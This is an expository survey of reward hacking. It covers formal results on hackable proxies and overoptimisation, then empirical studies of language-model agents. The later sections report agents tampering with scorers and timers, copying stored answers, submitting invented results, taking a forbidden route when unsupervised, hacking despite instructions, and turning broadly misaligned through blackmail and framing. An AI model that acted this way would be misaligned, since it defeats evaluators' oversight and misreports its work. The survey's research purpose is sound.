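Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

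In the vulnerability example, we can treat accuracy as the proxy and balanced accuracy as the true reward. Moving from the informed policy to the majority policy raises accuracy from 0.88 to 0.90 but lowers balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.50, so this pair of rewards is hackable.

A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal, so some simplified proxies are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because no choice scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but is worth 1 to the owner instead of 2.

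The paper's main theorem applies when policies can be random. It covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an "open" subset, a region where every action probability can shift slightly in either direction. Two rewards can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

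The proof relies on the fact that expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. For the detector, everything depends on the hit rate h, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate b:

$$\text{accuracy} = bh + (1-b)(1-f), \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f)$$

At a base rate of 10%, accuracy stays constant if the hit rate rises nine times as much as the false-alarm rate, while balanced accuracy stays constant if the two rise equally. Any increase in the hit rate that is between one and nine times the increase in the false-alarm rate therefore raises balanced accuracy and lowers accuracy. An example is a rise of 4 points in the hit rate and 1 point in the false-alarm rate. A policy that can shift the two rates in any direction can always make such a change. The conflict disappears only at a base rate of 50%, where the two measures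 are equal.

Ignoring bad policies doesn't make the proxy safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open subsets.

When the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The detector at a base rate of 20% gives an example.

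| Policy, at a 20% base rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Always "yes" | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Informed policy | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| "Yes" to half the alarms and a sixth of other cases | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy never rank any two of the first three policies in opposite orders, though accuracy breaks a tie in balanced accuracy. Adding the fourth policy makes this pair of measures hackable, because that policy scores higher than "always no" on balanced accuracy but lower on accuracy.

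*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in the theorem about finite sets. The theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, as they do in any set of two policies. A reward can rank two policies in the same order as the true reward, in the reverse order, or equally, and an equal ranking is not useful. The paper also proves that an agent can exploit almost any imperfect simulator if the set of policies is large, and gives a counterexample to show that a finite set does not guarantee a safe imperfect simulator.

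### Omitted attributes that share a resource

Hackability does not measure how bad the result could be. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a case in which the damage has no limit. In their model, people value L attributes, but the agent's proxy depends on only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond a certain point the agent can raise one only by lowering another.

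If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resource on a rewarded attribute.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to show that the loss grows without limit. Pushing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or unacceptable (formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set). At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns help to meet the first condition, since people gain less and less from a rewarded attribute while the omitted ones keep shrinking.

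Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. It falls no further because the limit applies to squares, so pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

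This theorem does not cover the majority policy, because accuracy counts both hits and correctly cleared code. It weights them badly but omits neither. A coding agent rewarded only for passing tests fits the theorem better, provided that writing readable code takes effort away from passing them. Otherwise, the reward would give the agent no reason to sacrifice readability.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss is avoidable in their model if people revise the proxy often enough, or if the agent can hold the omitted attributes constant. The second condition is hard to meet when nobody has listed those attributes.

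### Why the true reward can rise before it falls

The recommendation system improved before it got worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. These points fill a shape with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and optimisation roughly follows the steepest route in the proxy's direction.

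If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises at first. Eventually the route hits a face of the shape and has to continue along it, which may lower the true reward even though the proxy is still rising.

The detector follows this pattern at a base rate of 10%. Suppose its only input is whether each piece of code sets off an alarm, and it starts by answering "yes" at random half the time. Changing a "yes" to a "no" raises accuracy by an average of 0.125 when there is an alarm and 0.929 when there isn't. The steepest route therefore removes "yes" answers in both cases, but much faster when there is no alarm.

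| Stage | "Yes" after an alarm | "Yes" otherwise | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Route reaches a face | 15% | 0% | 0.897 | 0.544 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 0.900 | 0.500 |

At first, the detector stops flagging code that raised no alarm, which improves both accuracy and balanced accuracy. After that, it can gain accuracy only by ignoring the remaining alarms. During the last 0.003 increase in accuracy, balanced accuracy loses everything it had gained.

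Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy R₁ and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

Here η is the vector of action frequencies, and M removes the parts of the reward that the policy cannot affect. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved, and the right side is the steepest possible gain multiplied by sin θ. The inequality follows the paper's Corollary 1, although the printed pseudocode reverses it. For the detector, θ is about 87 degrees. The gain is as steep as possible on the first stretch, so training continues. Along the face, the gain per unit of distance drops to 13% of the steepest, so training stops at a balanced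 accuracy of 0.544.

The rule prevents the fall but leaves the detector far short of the 0.80 it could reach by following the alarms. Karwowski and colleagues collected 30,400 data points from small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, using proxies that blended the true reward with a second random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it again gave up reward, on average between 10% and 44% depending on the environment. Because the experiments used random blends in small environments, 19.3% is a poor estimate of how often such falls occur with rewards that people design.

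The guarantee also depends on θ. If θ is larger than the designer believes, the designer may stop optimising too late. Even a small error in a reward can change the best policy completely, so the size of the error doesn't show whether the reward is safe to optimise. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a task in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a goal, then needs a long time to return. If the proxy gives even a twentieth of the goal's reward in the intermediate state, the agent's best policy is to stay there permanently.

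### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

A designer is more likely to know how a proxy behaves in ordinary use than to know its angle to an unknown reward, so Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of a hackable proxy on ordinary use. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

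This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, because it does not count reversals between policies that are all better than the base policy. It also excludes proxies that nobody would choose, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

Whether optimising a proxy counts as hacking depends on the base policy. A reward of 5 points for each hit and 5/9 of a point for each safe piece cleared expresses balanced accuracy case by case. With the informed policy as the base, the correlation between this reward and the success reward is about 0.25. The majority policy maximises the success reward but has a lower balanced accuracy than the informed policy, so the success reward is a hackable proxy. If the base were a coin flip, the majority policy would match its balanced accuracy of 0.50, and the same behaviour would not count as hacking.

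The correlation can break down, as it did when trained cars blocked the ramp, because training changes which states the agent visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. Let Δ be the new policy's gain over the base policy, measured separately for the true reward and the proxy, and divided in each case by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

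The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of the new policy's visiting frequency to the base policy's for each state and action, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If the proxy gain exceeds the square-root term, the true reward must have risen too. This is a reason to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ².

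The bound is harder to meet when the correlation is weak. No policy can raise the proxy by more than √χ² standard deviations, and the true reward is certain to improve only if the policy achieves at least a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum. This fraction is 44% when r = 0.9 and 97% when r = 0.25. The early-stopping rule has the same form, since √(1 − r²) is sin θ if r is the cosine of θ. Both rules require the proxy to rise by enough relative to how far the policy has moved.

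The distance from the base policy has to account for the states the agent reaches as well as its choices in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with the glucose simulation, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the base policy but lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. In this simulation, the best χ² penalty on actions gave a median true reward of −74.8 thousand, no better than the base policy's −72.6 thousand, while a penalty on states and actions together gave −47.6 thousand. For a language model that writes one response and stops, the two penalties are the same.

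### Measured curves of overoptimisation

Language-model researchers had already measured how the true reward changes with distance from the starting policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

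They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: for each output of the new policy, take the logarithm of how much more likely it has become than under the old policy, then average. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed

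$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. By these formulas, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

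Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it held when they checked it with n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data gave higher gold rewards, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but they peaked at almost the same distance and did not exploit the proxy more. Pan and colleagues had earlier reported a different pattern in their simulations, where several larger networks did worse on the true reward.

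Random noise alone could not have caused the fall in the gold reward. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed, optimising the proxy partly selects for lucky noise, but the gold reward still keeps rising. With equal variances, it rises on average by half as much as the proxy. The errors in these experiments must therefore have had some other structure.

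Later measurements gave similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall in quality. The effect of the amount of data is also unsettled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

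A policy can also exploit the gold model. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar arrangement, and unrestricted training on the smaller model lowered the policy's score under the larger one from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not train a policy on the larger model for comparison, because they found that with enough optimisation a policy could hack it too.

### When rare, extreme errors defeat a KL penalty

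The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model is a multiple of the KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. Whether the penalty works depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

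A policy can raise its average proxy reward by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous errors. If a fraction 10/t of its outputs have an error above t and it otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more. The resulting KL divergence from the original policy depends on how rare such errors were under that policy.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above it | KL if the original chance was 1/t³ | KL if it was e^(−t) |
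|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in proxy reward remains. The policy earns a high proxy reward although 99.999% of its outputs are no better or worse than before. With the light tail, the KL divergence stays at about 10. Penalising the χ² divergence instead would prevent the exploit in this heavy-tailed case, because it grows with t and reaches about a million in the second row.

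Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true value. Independence is a strong requirement. In one of their counterexamples, errors occur only among mediocre outputs, so strong optimisation selects mediocre outputs, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

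Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences that one model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score unusually highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones. Because Gao and colleagues had seen the gold reward fall, even though the tails found here were light, Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in such models depend on the quality of the output.

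### What carries over to a success reward

A success reward cannot exceed 1, so it has no heavy tail and an agent cannot exploit rare, enormous errors in it. But bounding a reward does not make it correct. The majority policy earns its 0.90 without any extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues warn that forcing a reward into a fixed range can itself cause misspecification, for example if a trading agent's reward no longer distinguished large losses from ruinous ones.

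The ceiling also weakens the argument about omitted attributes, which assumes that the agent can always gain by diverting more resources. Once every output passes the check, a success reward gives the agent no reason to divert more, but also no reason to restore what it has already sacrificed.

The assumptions behind the hackability theorem hold well enough for language models. A model with a limited context has finitely many possible inputs and outputs, and it normally gives every next token some probability. A success reward is therefore hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

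The bound from correlated proxies is harder to use. A designer could estimate r by asking experts to grade a sample of the base policy's outputs, but the sample would probably miss rare exploits. Suppose one output in a million exploits the verifier, and training raises this to one in two. A sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of containing an exploit. The χ² divergence would be about 250,000, and its square root 500. A success reward that starts at an average of 0.5 can rise by only one standard deviation, so the bound would guarantee nothing useful. The overoptimisation curves come from learned reward models with continuous scores, and their derivation doesn't ensure that they apply to a verifier that only passes or fails an output.

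The usual reply to the impossibility theorem is that it covers all policies, whereas training reaches only a few. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They add that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would undervalue that policy.

The detector example with a 20% base rate supports the reply. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are hackable in this case, but the informed policy scores highest on both among policies based on the alarm. Any such policy whose accuracy is within 0.01 of the maximum has a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75, where the best possible is 0.80. Within this group, a policy can still have higher accuracy but lower balanced accuracy than another, but these reversals are small.

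The path training takes can lead to worse results than the optimum suggests. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a proxy can rank the best output first and still slow learning if it gives a bad output a middling reward, higher than the policy's initial average. Training may then stall near the bad output. At a 20% base rate, always answering "no" is a similar trap because it earns 0.80, which is well above a coin flip and slightly below the informed policy.

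At 10%, the reply is not reassuring, because the majority policy then maximises the proxy for an agent that sees only the alarm. The early drift towards "no" also makes that policy easy to reach in training.

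## How do language-model agents exploit their environments?

A vulnerability detector can exploit a success reward only through the answers it gives. A language-model agent that writes code, runs commands and edits files has more options, because the verifier is often another program on the same computer. The agent may be able to read that program, copy answers stored beside it or change how it works. It can also reason about how it will be scored before it starts the task.

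A short calculation shows when training favours an exploit. Suppose an agent uses the exploit in a share x of its attempts and works honestly in the rest. The verifier passes exploits with probability e and honest attempts with probability s. If a single adjustable number θ sets x, as the bias did for the blind detector, the expected success reward and its gradient are

$$J(\theta) = xe + (1-x)s, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = x(1-x)(e-s)$$

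Training makes the exploit more common whenever it passes more often than honest work. If the exploit passes 90% of the time (e = 0.9) and honest work passes 20% of the time (s = 0.2), the gradient is 0.007 when the agent tries the exploit in 1% of attempts and 0.175 when it tries it in half of them. Hacking can therefore stay rare for a while and then spread quickly. A harder task lowers s, which strengthens the incentive to hack even if the exploit is no easier.

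### METR's evaluations in 2025

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, gives them tasks in software development and AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) takes most of its examples from OpenAI's o3. In three of these, o3 tampered with the scoring, which the boat in the lagoon did not do. In the first, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. It found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer, so the result looked correct and almost instantaneous. In the second, o3 changed how the scorer compared two values so that they always matched. In the third, it replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success.

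An earlier version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of METR tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that this happened because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software connecting the model to its tools was different. The true rates could be higher, since each of METR's two detection methods missed some hacks that the other found.

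The boat-racing agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented, so it could not have known what its designers intended. Current language models can usually describe what a user wants. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to hack followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. METR asked after o3 had made its plan, so the "no" answers show that o3 could recognise the behaviour as unwanted, but not that it had considered this before being asked.

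METR also added different instructions to one optimisation task and ran o3 20 times with each. It counted how often the model's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
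| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, which is too small to rank the instructions. None of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. METR concedes that the Alzheimer's scenario was contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

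People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because people could cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

### Sibling models with and without reinforcement learning

METR's results do not show whether reinforcement learning made o3 hack, because they include no version of o3 trained without it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) came closer to such a comparison. It tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on the same tasks in a sandbox, an isolated workspace with no network access. The tasks came from four families, each with six steps. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the results to check whether the agent's work was correct. A separate set of rules flagged exploits in the log of the agent's actions,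 so a run could be correct and still count as an exploit.

In one task, o3 had to extract certain entries from a large log file. Doing this as intended took about eight tool calls, but o3 noticed a file of precomputed answers that the instructions did not mention and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a model. It read the program that checked submissions, found that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

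Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had an exploit rate of 0%. The rate was 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the highest of the 13 models. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero only with reinforcement learning.

| Task family | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
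|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log analysis | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up code | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Reconstructing records | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Overall | 0.6% | 13.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the overall rates are far apart, at 0.1–2.6% and 10.0–18.5%. Some of the smaller percentages are hard to reconcile with the sample, because each family has 60 scored steps (ten instances of six steps) and a single exploit should put its rate above 1%. The overall gap is too large for this discrepancy to change which rate is higher.

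The cause of the difference between R1-Zero and V3 is less certain. R1-Zero may have learned to exploit verifiers during reinforcement learning, or it may have missed something that V3 learned from worked examples, such as doing a task in the expected way. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. Other developers' models show a similar pattern, with GPT-4o at 0.9% and OpenAI's reasoning models between 6.8% and 11.8%, but those models also differ in ability and training data. Testing one model before and after reinforcement learning would better isolate its effect.

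### Harder tasks and hardened environments

Thaman also made each task harder without adding any new exploits. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and extra checks, and a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 0.6% to 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's increase is not statistically significant on its own, but increases in all 13 models are unlikely to be due to chance, so a model that never exploits easy tasks may still exploit hard ones.

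Evidence on longer chains of tasks is weaker. Thaman reports a sharp rise in exploits when five tasks depended on one another, and attributes it to the fifth task being the first whose result the agent can't check for itself. But each model attempted only five chains of each length, for a total of 65 per length, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% for five-task chains represents only about five chains.

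The calculation at the start of this section suggests why more capable models do not always hack more. A more capable model is more likely to make an exploit work, but it is also more likely to pass honestly. Published results are mixed. According to Rogero, the coding-software company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark paper found the same, except among Claude models, while the SpecBench benchmark paper found that more capable models hacked less.

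Hardening the environment had a much larger effect than METR's instructions. Thaman limited which files the agents could read, protected the scoring files, rejected malformed submissions, checked each step explicitly and randomised intermediate outputs. Together these measures cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. (The 13 published rates average only 4.6%, so the 6.5% must come from a different mix of runs.) The most effective single measure was stricter protection of the scoring process, which reduced the exploit rate by 41.5% in relative terms, followed by limits on file access at 36.9%.

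The share of tasks solved fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If every exploit had produced a pass that the agent couldn't get without cheating, the share could have fallen by as much as 5.7 points. Most of the exploits were evidently unnecessary or had not produced correct work.

Thaman modelled the unprotected version on common practice. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, also puts its test files where the agent can read them. The improvement is therefore relevant to real evaluations, but it applies to the exploits that these 13 models found. Thaman did not train any model against the hardened version, and a model trained that way might have learned new exploits.

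### Language models in the gridworlds

Neither METR nor Thaman could observe the rewards that had shaped the models they tested. A gridworld makes both the proxy and the true reward visible. In 2017, Leike and colleagues introduced the AI Safety Gridworlds, in which an agent moves around a small grid one square at a time. In the tasks with a misspecified reward, the proxy is called the observed reward and the true reward is called the hidden one. Three of these tasks are:

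- **Boat race.** The agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns its reward by crossing arrows in the right direction.
- **Absent supervisor.** A short route crosses a forbidden square. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it.
- **Tomato watering.** The agent should water plants, but it can alter its own observations so that every plant looks watered.

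In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and ran four language models in them without further training. The prompts showed the grid and the permitted actions but did not explain the goal, the reward or any safety rule. Each cell in the table gives the average observed reward, then the average hidden reward.

| Model | Boat race | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering |
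|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 / −14.0 | 14.8 / 0.4 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 / 12.7 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 / −9.1 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 / 48.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

Çağatan and Zhao call these results specification gaming, but the description fits some better than others. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow, much as the original boat circled in its lagoon. Unlike that boat, it earned less observed reward than it could have by racing properly. It received 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and received 24.1. In the absent-supervisor task, the models took the forbidden route whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would have avoided the penalty when the supervisor was present.

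A good hidden score can also be accidental. Another of the gridworlds tests whether an agent accepts being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on this test because it mistook the square that triggers the shutdown for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both observed and hidden reward, and the gap between the two appeared only later. The related DeepSeek models could not provide this before-and-after comparison. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth, which earned an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward near zero. In the absent-supervisor task, two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter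 model reached about 40 and 25, although the researchers had to stop its training before it converged.

The researchers conclude from this that reinforcement learning "does not correct these failures". They argue that a language model is competent enough to find a rewarding shortcut immediately and settles on it before trying the safe route. They tried giving credit to individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its past moves and rewarding randomness, but the models still converged on the same exploits.

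In the absent-supervisor task, training raised the larger models' hidden reward well above its starting point, even as a gap opened between the hidden and observed rewards. The largest model's observed reward of 40 is about the maximum, so it must rarely have incurred the penalty. It had probably learned to take the safe route when supervised and the forbidden one when not, a policy that gives a better average result but is more worrying.

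In the boat race, the back-and-forth policy earned about 22, and the untrained model that completed laps earned 24. If the episodes were equally long, the observed reward hardly favoured laps, and a model that discovered them would have gained little by switching. The problem would then lie mostly in the reward, which none of the attempted fixes changed. Training worked at every model size in a gridworld where the observed and hidden rewards were the same and the agent had to avoid lava in a new layout.

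However, a correct reward was not always enough. In a gridworld set on an island, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and brought a smaller penalty than wandering about. This failure was similar to the parked car's.

### Learned exploits, improvised exploits and unclear instructions

A model that hacks during an evaluation usually gains nothing from it, because the score is not used in training. METR therefore treats such behaviour as evidence of a habit acquired earlier, in training environments that resembled the evaluation. Attempts to hack that cannot succeed also suggest a habit. In one METR task, o3 often assumed that it had been given the answers to a set of programming problems and wrote code to read them, although no answers had been provided.

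Other exploits look improvised. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers on the internet and decoded them. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failures. A model is unlikely to have memorised such a long sequence of steps for a particular test, though training may have taught it to look for shortcuts in general. It is hard to tell improvised exploits from ones learned in training in commercial models, because outsiders can't inspect the training environments. The difference matters to developers because fixing a training environment will not protect an evaluation from an exploit that the model invents during the evaluation.

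Agents may also try to find out how the scoring works. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

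Some cases that researchers count as hacking may be misunderstandings. METR left one task out of its 2025 results because it couldn't tell which runs were hacks. The task allowed only a few basic operations, and models often used forbidden ones that the scorer didn't detect. They might have been exploiting the scorer or might have forgotten the rule. METR also suggests that a model may treat some evaluations as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome, especially in cybersecurity, where the task already requires hacking.

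The same doubt applies to parts of Thaman's benchmark. It counts any reading of the folder with the precomputed answers as an exploit, although the instructions never placed that folder off limits. A colleague who found and used a ready-made index of the logs might earn praise for saving time. Cursor's results are open to a similar doubt. Cursor used a model to audit Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on a coding benchmark, and the auditor judged that in 63% of them Opus had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Programmers routinely look up known fixes, and doing so is cheating here only because the benchmark is meant to measure something else.

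Çağatan and Zhao tested whether ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without that instruction. They infer that unclear instructions are not the main cause. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and the rest may reflect a difference in ability. They also didn't repeat the test with GPT-5-mini, the model that had shown the back-and-forth behaviour most clearly.

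Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation for o3, which planned to hack in at least 70% of runs after METR had told it not to cheat, not to reward hack or not to take shortcuts. It is also hard to explain R1-Zero's invented evaluation results as a misreading.

### Does hacking spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to exploit tests may also start to misbehave in other ways. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect after reinforcement learning on coding environments from the company's production training. Models that had learned to hack these environments also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. According to Rogero, later training on human feedback removed the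 misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

As a control, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models with prompts that presented hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. These models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned, so the misalignment depended on how the training presented the exploits as well as on the exploits themselves. The researchers described the exploits in prompts or additional training documents, so the models did not have to discover them unaided. Other groups could not repeat the experiment exactly because they lacked access to Claude's weights and the original environments.

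Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and included hints in the prompt about how to pass them anyway. After 24 steps of GRPO, the models that learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt. They then measured misalignment with an automated auditor and two staged scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

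Misalignment rose as models learned to hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack or in a version of the environment with the exploits removed. These controls may be weaker than they look, because training may have barely changed the models. When the tests are wrong and no exploit works, an attempt has little chance of earning a reward, and GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails. Inoculation prompting provides a better control, since models trained with it learned to hack and still scored about the same on misalignment as models that had not.

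How learning to hack affects a model's other behavior seems to depend on what the model already associates with hacking. Jose and Stastny trained one copy of the model on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. After this copy learned to hack, its answers to ethical questions became markedly more consequentialist. The original model's answers did not change this way after it learned to hack, so the documents had created the link.

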